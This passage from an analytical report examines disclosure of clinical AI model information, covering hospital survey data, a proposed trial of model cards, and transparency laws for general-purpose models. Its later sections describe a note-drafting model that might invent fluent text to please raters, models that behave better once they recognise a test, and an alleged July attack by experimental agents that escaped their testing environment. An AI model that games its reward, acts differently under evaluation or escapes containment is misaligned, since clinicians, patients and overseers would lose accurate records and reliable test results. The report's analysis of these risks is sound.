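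Zhu's patients were not the intended readers of the attributes, and the experiment's questions had no wrong answers. About 84% said the labels were easy to understand, but people who misread a figure might well say the same. In another study, *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* (2025), patients expected their clinicians to explain such labels. The clinicians in Mingels's interviews would probably struggle to find time to do so.

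### Why some information helped and some did not

The table compares the four experiments that measured something close to a decision.

| Information | When people read it | What they could do about a problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations of single predictions | While diagnosing a patient | Disregard the prediction | No clear protection from a biased model |
| Drug facts boxes | Before choosing a drug | Choose the other drug | Far more people recognised the better drug |
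| Datasheet | While planning a project | Change or replace the data, or stop | More people raised a problem, but chance could explain it |
| Fuller risk report | After a first choice of model | Switch to the other model | Better reasons, but no right answer |

Timing seems important. The information most clearly helped people when their task was to make a choice, and most clearly failed when they had to interpret it in the middle of another task. But no experiment gave the same document to people at different times. The explanations may instead have failed because they were hard to understand, and might have done no better in a committee meeting.

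The ability to act does not guarantee a good decision either. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study could have ignored the model and had the X-rays and laboratory results they needed to decide without it, but they had no clear sign that this particular prediction was wrong. The people comparing heartburn drugs had that kind of sign because they could see a poor result next to a better one. A hospital committee reading one tool's attributes would have seen an AUC of 0.70 with nothing to compare it to, and a second tool might have reported a different measure.

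Length is a smaller problem than critics of disclosure suggest, at least for readers with the time and a reason to look things up. The engineers in Boyd's study returned to a document they had at first found too long. A nurse responding to an alert can't go back through a long document. Mingels's interviewees suggested a short summary with more detail on request, which would suit both kinds of reader. A shorter document isn't necessarily clearer, though. Wang and colleagues warn that material can look simple and still omit something critical, and they advise testing it on its intended readers.

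Training probably matters too, although none of these experiments varied it. In Zhu's experiment, information about high accuracy raised trust by 22 points among patients who were good at reading health information and by 11 points among the rest. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (2026), a European interview study, reports that clinicians lack the structured training, the time and the information from manufacturers that they need to check AI tools themselves. A hospital could train the five or ten members of a committee much more easily than every nurse and doctor who sees a score.

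### A trial of the 31 attributes

A trial of the attributes should test hospital committees that approve tools, because they are the readers most likely to benefit. Researchers could build twelve predictive tools from real patient records, planting one fault in each of six and leaving the other six sound. The faults could be the six common ones: unfamiliar patients, a proxy target, leaked information, a subgroup gap, drift, and a use outside the intended purpose. Because the researchers had built every tool, they would know which fault, if any, each one had, and the accuracy figures on the cards would be genuine.

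Each committee would receive one of three sets of documents, chosen at random, for all twelve tools.

| Group | What the committee reads |
|---|---|
| No card | A one-page product description with the tool's name, purpose and price |
| Partial card | The same page, plus the least the 2024 rule allowed: 20 entries in general terms and 11 marked as unavailable |
| Full card | The same page, plus all 31 entries with specific facts and test results |

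The partial card is essential because comparing full cards with no cards would test a much better disclosure than the rule guaranteed. *Public Understanding of Risk and Benefit of Mifepristone* (2025), a trial of drug information, used a similar design. It assigned 330 women to read a proposed one-page form, the same form with figures on risks and benefits added, or the drug company's longer document. Comparing the first two forms isolates the effect of the figures, which the original facts box trials could not do.

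For each tool, the committee would approve it, reject it or ask for a local test, and give its reason. The reasons would show whether the committee had found the error, since it might reject a sepsis model over its price without noticing that the score depends mainly on antibiotic orders. Including sound tools is just as important. If committees with full cards rejected five of the six faulty tools but also five of the six sound ones, the cards would have made them cautious without helping them tell good tools from bad.

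The tool whose fault is leaked information provides another check. None of the 31 attributes would reveal that fault, so a full card should not help a committee find it. If committees with full cards rejected this tool more often too, the extra rejections would probably reflect general suspicion.

The trial would not have to be enormous. Suppose committees without cards spot 30% of the faults, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%. If every judgement were independent, the number of judgements on faulty tools needed in each group would be:

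(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 90

A committee that spots one fault is more likely to spot the next, so its six judgements provide less information than one judgement from each of six committees would. If this doubles the number of judgements needed, each group requires 180, from 30 committees. With four members in each committee, the whole trial would need 360 people, fewer than the 457 clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study. Detecting a smaller improvement, or comparing individual faults, would require many more.

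A limit of about ten minutes for each tool would keep the task to two hours and make it more realistic, since a real committee has other business. Another group could receive the full card and a few required questions, to test whether Boyd's direct questions work for committees too. The trial could not show whether developers run more tests when they know customers will see the results, because the researchers would write all the cards.

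The committees would also know they were being watched, and would probably read more carefully than usual. A failure would therefore be more informative than a success. If careful readers with full cards still approved the faulty tools, busier readers would be unlikely to do better, whereas good results would show only that the cards can work when people read them carefully.

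## Surveys and hospital reports: who uses the disclosures

Many hospitals already have the kind of committee that such a trial would recruit. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed a national survey for ONC and found that 66% of hospitals with predictive tools had a committee or task force specifically accountable for evaluating them in 2024. Department leaders were accountable at 60% of hospitals and IT staff at 41%. Most hospitals named more than one group, and only 3% named nobody. Most hospitals with predictive tools therefore already had people responsible for evaluating them when developers had to start supplying source attributes in January 2025.

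Nobody seems to have published a count of how often these people, or clinicians, opened the attributes. ASTP/ONC, which claimed that clinicians seldom did, has worked with the American Hospital Association (AHA) on this survey since 2008 and has helped pay for it. It could have obtained a national estimate cheaply by adding one question, such as whether a committee had read the attributes of any tool it approved that year. The AHA collected answers from April to October 2025, when the attributes had been in hospitals' software for months and before the office proposed the repeal in December. None of the AI questions that researchers have reprinted from the survey mentions the attributes.

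The survey covers a closely related decision, whether to test a tool on the hospital's own patients. Hospitals reported how often they run such tests, and a committee that finds a blank or vague entry should usually run one.

### Local testing before the duty began

The AHA sends its survey to the chief executive of every US hospital and asks that whoever knows most about the hospital's information technology answer it. In 2024, 71% of the 2,080 hospitals with usable answers had predictive tools connected to their record software, up from 66% in 2023. The last three columns of the table give the share of hospitals with such tools that had tested or monitored all or most of their tools. Critical access hospitals are mostly remote and have about 25 beds at most.

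| Hospitals | Use predictive tools | Tested for accuracy | Tested for bias | Monitored after installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Critical access | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Customers of the largest record company | 90% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
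| Customers of other record companies | 50% | 52% | 45% | 49% |

About half of all hospitals used predictive tools and had tested most of them for accuracy. Among independent hospitals, the share was only about 15%.

Belonging to a hospital system mattered much more than size. Large hospitals were only nine percentage points more likely than small ones to have tested most of their tools for accuracy, but hospitals in systems were 35 points more likely than independent ones. A system can pay for one team of statisticians to serve all its hospitals. The choice of software mattered almost as much, although customers of Epic, the largest health records company, also tend to be bigger and richer.

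The national improvement between 2023 and 2024 came from hospitals that were already ahead, which widened the gap. The share of Epic's customers that had tested most of their tools for accuracy rose from 69% to 80%, while the share among other companies' customers barely changed, from 53% to 52%. The share among independent hospitals fell from 44% to 41%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

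Hospitals that built their own models were also more likely to test them than hospitals that used models from their health record company, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Unlike a hospital that builds its own model, one that buys a model doesn't have the training data or know exactly what the model predicts, so it has more reason to test the model and more need of the developer's description.

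The 2024 survey closed three months before the disclosure duty began, so its results are only a baseline and cannot show whether the duty helped. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed the 2025 survey but did not report how many hospitals tested their tools. Even a clear rise in testing that year would have been hard to attribute to the disclosures, because hospitals' own duty to look for discriminatory tools took effect in May 2025.

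### Why the published figures disagree

The best-known estimate of local testing comes from a 2025 *Health Affairs* paper by Paige Nong and colleagues. They used answers from 2,425 hospitals in the 2023 survey, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, where Nong works. Healthcare Dive reports that 61% of hospitals had tested their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Chang and colleagues give 80% for accuracy and 73% for bias, using the same 2023 survey.

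The figures probably differ because the studies counted hospitals differently. Hospitals could answer that they had tested all, most, some, few or none of their models. Chang and colleagues' higher figures include every hospital that had tested at least a few. When they count only hospitals that answered "all" or "most", they get 63% and 44%, very close to Nong's results. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (2025) uses the same stricter definition for the 2024 survey. The stricter definition is better for judging safety, because a hospital that has tested one of its ten tools could still be relying on nine it knows little about.

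In 2024, 82% of hospitals with predictive tools had tested at least a few of them for accuracy and 15% did not know, which leaves about 3% that had tested none. At 21% of hospitals, the person who supposedly knew most about the technology did not know whether anyone had tested it for bias.

The lower figure for 2025 reflects changes in how use was measured rather than a sudden fall in use. Richwine and colleagues report that 57% of hospitals had predictive tools integrated with their records in 2025, compared with 71% in 2024. The 2024 figure excludes hospitals that answered "don't know", while the 2025 figure counts them as non-users. In 2024 the AHA also asked about any model that displayed its output in the record software or in an app launched from it. In 2025 it asked separately about integrated and non-integrated tools, and some hospitals may have put those apps in the second group.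 Counting both groups, 69% of hospitals used predictive tools in 2025.

The share of hospitals counted as using predictive tools depends on the definition, and a stricter one would lower it further. *Hospital market concentration and hospital adoption of artificial intelligence and machine learning* uses the same 2025 survey but counts a hospital as a user of a technology only if it has both integrated and separate tools. In Richwine and colleagues' data, 57% of hospitals had integrated predictive tools, 57% had separate ones and 69% had at least one kind, so about 45% must have had both (57 + 57 − 69).

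All these estimates probably overstate how common local testing is. Only 51% of hospitals answered in 2024. *From exchange to action*, which uses the same survey, notes that small, rural, independent and government-owned hospitals were less likely to respond, possibly because they had fewer resources. Researchers give more weight to the small hospitals that did answer, but this corrects only part of the problem, because a small hospital with staff free to fill in a long survey is also more likely to have staff free to test a model.

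The question's wording adds to the overestimate because it covers tests on data from "your hospital or health system". A rural hospital could truthfully report a test run by a sister hospital in a distant city, even if the test included none of the rural hospital's patients. Nobody checked the answers. Hospitals also did not have to say how large a test was, so a comparison of 50 cases counted as much as Duke's study of its readmission score.

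The responses are also less independent than their number suggests. Among for-profit hospitals, exactly 85% reported testing for accuracy in 2023, and the same share reported testing for bias. Both figures were 83% the next year. Among for-profit hospitals with predictive tools, the share that had built some of them fell from 83% to 43% over the same year. A few large chains probably answered for all their hospitals and then changed their answers, since so many hospitals are unlikely to have abandoned their own models in a year.

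### Where a disclosure enters a committee's work

There is little research on what committees do with model information. For *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026) searched for studies on AI regulation and governance in US hospitals. Only 22 of the 1,065 records they found met their criteria. Much of the other literature describes what committees ought to do. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a review of such advice, found that most frameworks recommend validating or evaluating a tool. One framework has governance teams test the tool on the hospital's data and consider its performance, privacy, legal compliance, patient safety, and fit with clinical work and existing software. Source attributes would inform only part of that assessment.

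*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* cites interviews at academic medical centres that identified "well-defined", "emerging" and "interpersonal" types of governance, depending on a centre's resources. In a well-defined process, staff can require the attributes before approving software. In an interpersonal one, which presumably depends on personal relationships, a missing entry may not delay approval. Informal approval is probably more common outside academic centres, since most hospitals have fewer specialist staff.

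*ONC HTI-1*, the guide that tells academic centres to collect the attributes when someone first requests a tool, also warns that a developer's failure to provide the documents transfers risk to the hospital, which gives centres a reason to insist on them. The guide says the attributes include the dates of the training data and a version history, and that clinicians should be able to see them without leaving the clinical workflow, but the 2024 rule guaranteed none of this. A committee using the guide could have obtained better information by asking for more than the rule required, or could have rejected a compliant developer by mistake.

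No published case seems to follow a tool from purchase to monitoring where its users had the attributes. Duke began adopting Epic's readmission model years before the rule, but the process is documented well enough to work out where the attributes could have mattered.

| Decision | What Duke did | Disclosure that could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Which model to use | Considered building one or buying elsewhere, then chose Epic's | A poor result at comparable hospitals |
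| Which patients to score | Included general medicine patients, for whom the AUC was below 0.70 | Results for that group, though the rule did not require results by type of ward |
| Where to set the cut-off | Flagged the top quarter, because staff could help that many | Sensitivity at that cut-off, which the developer could omit |
| What to do for flagged patients | Had doctors discuss each one with a case manager | An exact definition of the outcome, showing that it included returns nobody could prevent |
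| Whether to keep the model | Reviewed its performance every quarter | Notice of an update, which would be a reason to test again early |

Disclosure could most easily have changed the first decision, since Duke had not yet committed to a model. But under the 2024 rule, Duke could have read entries only for Epic's model, not for one that an outside company sold directly to hospitals.

The second decision is a reason not to expect too much from a card, because a committee can understand a poor figure and still reasonably approve the tool. Staff used the score for general medicine patients despite its weak result in Duke's own tests, which were better evidence than any developer's figure would have been. They may have been right to, because even a mediocre ranking can be a better way to allocate follow-up calls than no ranking.

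An exact entry would have been most useful for the fourth decision. If the developer had stated that the model predicted all unplanned returns, Duke could have asked case managers to look for preventable causes before booking a visit. A local test would not have shown the need for this check, because it would have compared the scores with all unplanned returns too.

A hospital that builds its own model can investigate such questions without asking anyone. UC Davis Health, which runs two hospitals and serves 160,000 patients, developed a model to predict who would need emergency or unplanned hospital care in the next 12 months. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes how its researchers checked the model for bias. They produced predictions from one year of records, then used another year of records to compare those predictions with actual admissions and emergency visits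 for patients of different races, genders and neighbourhoods. A hospital that had bought a similar model could do the same, but it would first have to learn from the developer exactly which visits the model was meant to predict. It would also need two years of data and someone to analyse them.

### Voluntary cards and guidance

Several organisations offer documents that could replace the federal list. The Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, has its own model card, for example. Nobody seems to have published how many tools have this card, or whether any hospital has rejected a tool because of it.

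Duke's innovation institute, DIHI, has updated the one-page "Model Facts" label that helped inspire the rule. DIHI's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* explains that the new version is designed to cover all 31 attributes and that anyone may copy and adapt it, even for commercial use. A small hospital can therefore get a good form for free, but filling it in is harder because only the developer knows most of the answers.

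The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits hospitals, has worked with the Coalition on guidance for using AI responsibly. Aidoc's *Transparency as the new normal for clinical AI* describes a draft in which transparency, risk assessment and bias monitoring are essential. Aidoc sells AI to hospitals and presents disclosure as good for business, partly because it makes purchasing easier. It also concedes that without a standard format "every AI vendor can define transparency differently". This is the main weakness of voluntary cards, because a developer can choose the format that makes its product look best.

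Guidance from an accreditor could matter more than another template. Hospitals take accreditation seriously, so if the Joint Commission made it conditional on having model information, they would all have to ask developers for the same facts at about the same time. Developers would find thousands of requests much harder to ignore than one. While the guidance is voluntary, it mainly helps hospitals that already have the staff to follow it.

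*HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reports that hospitals and others in the sector, responding to the department's inquiry, asked for help with governance and with evaluating AI tools. HHS officials described these requests in June 2026, four months before they published the repeal. The requests contradict the idea that hospitals could already judge their tools without help, though they do not prove that hospitals valued the source attributes.

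### Contract terms and who can get them

After 28 December, a hospital that wants a right to the same information will usually have to put it in a contract. Unlike the 2024 rule, a contract can cover any seller, and it can require information the rule omits, such as the exact definition of the outcome.

Richwine and colleagues found that among hospitals with predictive tools in 2025, 74% used some from their electronic health record company and 68% used some from other companies. Generative AI had spread to 77% of hospitals. Of those, 85% used generative AI from outside companies and 61% used it from their record company. Much of this software, such as tools that turn a recorded consultation into a clinical note, was never subject to the disclosure duty unless a record company supplied it.

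A useful clause would require more than a completed list. For a readmission score, it might require the developer to state which returns to hospital count as readmissions, give the sensitivity and specificity at the hospital's own cut-off, and warn the hospital before changing the model. It might also entitle the hospital to a refund if the score did much worse in an agreed test than the developer had promised, since a false or outdated figure would otherwise cost the developer little.

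Someone then has to enforce the contract. Nonalgorithmic reports that Medicare checked the six companies in its pilot of AI-assisted treatment approvals and, in the first three months, sent compliance demands to four of them over late decisions, denials that appeared to be wrong and a website that was not ready on time. These problems arose even though Medicare has lawyers, auditors and enormous purchasing power. A hospital that signs a good contract but never checks the results may be no safer than one without a contract.

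Independent hospitals are the most likely to lose out. In 2024, 82% of those with predictive tools got some from their medical records company, about the same as in multi-hospital systems. But only 23% had built any themselves, compared with 55% in systems, and 40% had bought any from another company, compared with 54%. Independent hospitals therefore depend more on their medical records company, and they cannot credibly threaten to leave it over an incomplete model card. Small ones would also struggle to use a refund clause, because they could take years to see enough patients for the agreed test.

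Small hospitals could reduce these disadvantages by negotiating together, through a state hospital association or a purchasing group, and by pooling their test results. They would have to agree on one set of terms and measure outcomes the same way, and a developer could still refuse those terms.

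## What carries over to general-purpose AI models

Many newer tools in health record software, including those that draft clinical notes, run on a language model that another company built for general use. The software vendor can describe its own screens and instructions, but only the model's developer knows what data the model was trained on and how it behaved in testing. A hospital cannot get those facts through a contract with a vendor that does not have them, so it depends partly on disclosure rules that lawmakers wrote without hospitals in mind.

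### The rules in force in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Most of the documentation is not public. The Commission's AI Office can request it, and companies that build on a model, or intend to, get their own version. A company that makes health-record software can therefore ask for a language model's documentation before choosing the model, whereas the 2024 rule gave hospitals access only once they were customers.

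The AI Office can also evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers, and companies that build on a model and think its developer has told them too little.

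California has two relevant laws, both in force since 1 January 2026. The first, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI offered to Californians, regardless of the developer's size, to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the summary's 12 topics, which include the data's sources, size and collection dates, and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted material. *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (Crowell, 2025) points out that the law does not define "high-level" or provide a compliance mechanism.

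The resulting summaries can be very general. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all the company's systems into broad sources such as public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. This list would fit most large language models, and a doctor could not tell from it whether a model had learned from current treatment guidelines.

AB 2013 may not survive in its present form. The AI company xAI argues that the law compels speech and forces it to reveal trade secrets. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law for xAI, so the duty still applies while the company appeals. The appeals court heard the case on 18 November but had published no decision by 28 November. California told the court that the disclosed facts "will help consumers decide" between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before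 US appellate court* (2026). ONC made a similar prediction about hospitals in 2023, but two years later it could find no evidence that the prediction had come true.

The second Californian law, SB 53, covers "frontier" models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. A developer that releases such a model must publish a report giving the developer's contact details and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. For each new model, they must summarise their assessments of those risks and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

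SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The definition covers only certain causes, such as a weapon, or a cyberattack that the model carries out without human supervision. It would not cover a model that regularly wrote the wrong dose into patients' notes. For a hospital, "intended uses" is probably the most useful entry that SB 53 requires.

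Developers published much of this before any law required it, in system cards, reports that describe a model's abilities, risks and test results. SB 53 lets developers use a system card in place of a separate report. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the state proposals that became law were the modest ones, which mirror industry practice. Such laws add little information at first, but they make it harder for a company to stop publishing when a result is embarrassing.

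The table compares these duties with the clinical one, which remains in force until 28 December.

| | 2024 clinical rule | EU AI Act | AB 2013 | SB 53 | System cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who discloses | Makers of certified record software | Developers of general-purpose models | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | Developers of the largest models | Developers that choose to |
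| To whom | Selected staff at customer hospitals | AI Office and companies building on the model; the public sees the training summary | Public | Public, with some reports only for the state | Public |
| What | 31 facts about each predictive tool | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary, and risk measures for the most advanced models | 12 topics about training data | Intended uses and catastrophic risks | Whatever the developer selects |
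| Who verifies | Nobody | AI Office can demand documents and test models | Nobody routinely | Nobody routinely | Outside testers, if the developer invites them |
| What a false entry could lead to | Action against the product's certificate | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Suit under unfair competition law | Penalty of up to $1 million | Suit for misleading the public, or an SB 53 penalty |

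### What a false entry costs

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it. In the EU, a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements covers only those about catastrophic risk and the company's own safety plan, and it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer exaggerated how well its model summarised medical records, California would have to use a different law, as Texas did in its 2024 settlement with a health AI company.

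Penalties for false statements may also encourage silence. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that companies would find it safest to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The required summaries limit this, because a large developer cannot skip the subject, but it can still write in general terms, as the second company did in the invented example of the readmission score.

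A published assurance can matter later even if few people read it when it appears. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that July, in which agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face for about two and a half days. In the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, while missing signs that its agents had already escaped the testing environment. The state could not have made this part of its case if OpenAI had never described its testing. No court has ruled on the allegations yet. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53, so older law may matter as much as the new disclosure duties.

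### How much model developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed measurements. It scores 13 companies on 100 items covering how a company built its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it. Each item has a definition and an example of an adequate disclosure. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public information.

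| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 exaggerates the decline in transparency. In 2025 the researchers changed the items and made several of them stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which tied for the lowest score at 14. The 2024 average had also risen partly because companies gave the researchers previously unpublished information.

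Stricter items cannot fully explain the lower scores, however. Between 2024 and 2025, Amazon lost two points and Anthropic five, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, although all five faced the same stricter items. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported the computing power and energy used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not.

IBM's score of 95 suggests that trade secrets do not explain most of the other companies' omissions. IBM and the two companies ranked just below it sell mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues found that such companies were considerably more open than those selling to consumers. This fits the argument that professional buyers get more information than the public does, though the evidence comes from very few companies.

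Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. This resembles the antibiotics problem in Epic's first sepsis model, since in both cases the model has access to something close to the answer. If a language model scores 95% on medical exam questions, a hospital cannot tell whether it has learned medicine or has seen the questions before.

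The 2025 edition was finished before either Californian law took effect and before the EU could impose fines. Its scores are therefore mainly a baseline, like the results of the hospital survey that closed before the clinical duty began.

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) examined 74,970 collections of model files on Hugging Face, where model cards are voluntary, using data from October 2022. Only 32,111, or about 43%, had a card, but these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. More popular models had longer cards, but developers had left many sections empty. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) later checked 100 cards and found that over 90% described the model's architecture and the measures used to test it, while only about 60% mentioned unsuitable uses. Epic's early briefs had a similar pattern, with good coverage of facts that the developer had little to lose by revealing.

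Recent laws may be moving some information out of public view. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, which reviewed 13 developers, warns that both voluntary commitments and legislation increasingly focus on private disclosure. California's SB 53, for example, exempts incident reports and assessments of internal risks from the state's public records law. Companies may be more candid in private, but private reports help only if officials read them and act, and hospitals cannot see them.

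### A clinical card for a language model

Suppose a health-record company adds a tool that drafts clinic visit notes from recordings and answers doctors' questions about patients' records. The tool runs on another company's general-purpose model. The 2024 rule would probably cover it, since ASTP/ONC expected models that draft notes to count as predictive tools. The table shows how the record company might honestly fill in five kinds of entry. The company and all the figures are invented.

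| Entry | What the record company writes | Use to a hospital committee |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Drafts notes of adult outpatient visits in English for a doctor to check and sign. Finds facts in the patient's record. Not for choosing drugs or doses. | High, because the committee can compare it with the hospital's plans |
| Training data | Another company's model, trained on public web pages, licensed text, user data and synthetic data. That company has not told us which medical sources it used. We adjusted the model on 5,000 clinic notes from two city hospitals. | Low, except for the last sentence |
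| External validation | Doctors at two other hospitals checked 300 drafts from adult clinics in March. Nobody outside our company has tested the answers to questions. | High for drafts, and a clear warning about answers |
| Performance | No dangerous errors in the 300 drafts. 9% omitted something the doctor would have included. | Moderate, because it depends on what counts as dangerous |
| Updates | We switch to a new model about four times a year and repeat the 300-draft test each time. | High, because it shows how soon the results expire |

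The statement of intended use is as informative here as it would be for a sepsis score, but it does less to limit how people use the tool. Staff can do only a few things with a score from 0 to 100, whereas a doctor can type any question into a chat box, including one about doses. A warning against asking about doses works only if each doctor knows and remembers it. The health record company could instead program the tool to decline such questions. It could then report on the tool's card how often the tool declines when it should.

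The entry on training data loses most of its value for a general-purpose model. For a readmission score, a rural hospital can ask whether the developer's patients resembled its own. Nobody can compare a hospital's patients with billions of web pages, and a full list of the pages would not help much. External validation therefore becomes more important, because it shows how the tool performs on similar patients. The 5,000 notes used to adjust the tool are an exception, because a rural hospital can reasonably worry that a tool adjusted on city hospitals' notes will handle the rural hospital's abbreviations and referral habits poorly.

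A tool that drafts notes may have no AUC to report, because a draft note is not a score that ranks patients. Someone has to read the drafts and decide which errors count, which raises the same problem as defining sepsis. One company may count every wrong medicine name as dangerous, and another may count only those that reached a patient. A language model could read the drafts more cheaply, but someone would then have to check its judgements.

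Even with an agreed definition, 300 clean drafts are weak evidence of safety. If a share *p* of all drafts contains a dangerous error, the chance of finding none in *n* independent drafts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, so the test can rule out only error rates above roughly:

3 ÷ 300 = 1%

A hospital that produces 1,000 drafts a day could still get up to ten dangerous ones daily. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, doctors would have to read about 30,000 drafts without finding a dangerous error. At five minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours, and a company that switched models four times a year would need 10,000 hours annually to repeat the review for each model. Few companies would pay for this, so honest cards for such tools will usually leave considerable uncertainty.

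The figure is even less certain because the tool's performance depends on context. The same model may do well on a short visit and badly on a long one with an interpreter, and the record company can change the tool's behaviour by rewriting its instructions to the model. The model developer's system card describes the model under different instructions and tasks, so its results are only a rough guide to the finished tool. The record company's own card is a closer guide, but a hospital changes the tool again if it adds its own templates.

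These problems suggest that the card should include less about the origin of the data and more about the tests, the exact version tested, the instructions in use, and how much notice customers get before a change. The hospital also needs information from both the model's developer and the health-record company. The 2024 rule put the whole duty on the health-record company, which could not account for another company's training data. The EU requires the model's developer to inform the companies that build on the model. This fits the supply chain better, but other rules or contracts must still cover what the health-record company tells the hospital.

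### What a card can say about misaligned behaviour

A language model can also be trained toward the wrong target. Developers first train it to predict text and then usually reward answers that human raters or automated graders prefer. Their approval is a proxy, as health costs were in the algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs. A note-drafting tool trained this way might learn to fill a gap in the recording with fluent text, because a note that looks complete pleases a reader who never heard the visit. Researchers call a model misaligned if it pursues something other than what its developer or users intend.

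A card could state how the developer rewarded the model, but readers would have to work out for themselves what might go wrong. Checking would also be harder for them than it was for the researchers who exposed the cost algorithm. That algorithm gave a patient the same score whether or not anyone was studying it, so its past scores were good evidence of its behaviour. A language model may recognise a test and behave better than in ordinary use. The calculation above would then fail, however many drafts doctors read, because it assumes that the tested cases resemble real ones.

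Other misbehaviour may appear only in testing, because testers put the model in situations ordinary users never create. A developer that reports such a result on its card may alarm a hospital more than the result warrants, while a competitor that never ran the test has nothing to report. Grossman's argument about untested products applies here too, and buyers who penalise a developer for disclosing such a result will discourage other developers from testing.

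Timing also limits what a card can disclose. SB 53 requires a public report only when a developer releases a model, and the models behind the July attack on Hugging Face were experimental. Large developers send the state summaries of risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, but the state must keep those summaries confidential.

The most useful entry on misalignment would describe how the developer tested for it, because a reader would learn very little from "no misaligned behaviour found" alone. It would state which behaviours the developer tested for, how many attempts were made, how often each behaviour occurred, whether the model showed signs of recognising the test, and whether outsiders could choose their own tests.

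### Adding audits, incident reports and monitoring

The case for starting with disclosure alone is stronger for general-purpose models than it was for sepsis scores. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandated transparency is the right first step because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A legislature that prescribed tests in 2024 might well have chosen ones that no longer matter. Developers also have much of the relevant expertise. Disclosure is less burdensome than detailed rules, and lawmakers can use it to learn which stricter rules would be worth having.

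The clinical rule ran for almost two years without producing public evidence about who read the entries or whether they were accurate. SB 53 should do somewhat better, since the state must publish anonymised information about serious incidents every year from January 2027. But the law does not require anyone to find out whether customers use the transparency reports.

People disagree about whether SB 53 includes verification at all. The law follows the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the governor's expert group. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says this approach lets companies design their own safety practices and empowers government to check their claims. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely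 on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's text supports this objection. It protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general sue, but it does not let any official inspect a model, a power the EU's AI Office has. Singer and colleagues themselves want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

Outside tests have the better record in hospitals. Michigan's independent study of Epic's first sepsis model revealed problems that the company's own figures had not, and Epic released a revised model within about a year. An outside audit could do the same for a language model. Auditors could choose test cases the developer had never seen, which would reduce overlap with the training data, and could compare several models using the same definition of an error. Small hospitals would benefit most because they cannot run such tests themselves.

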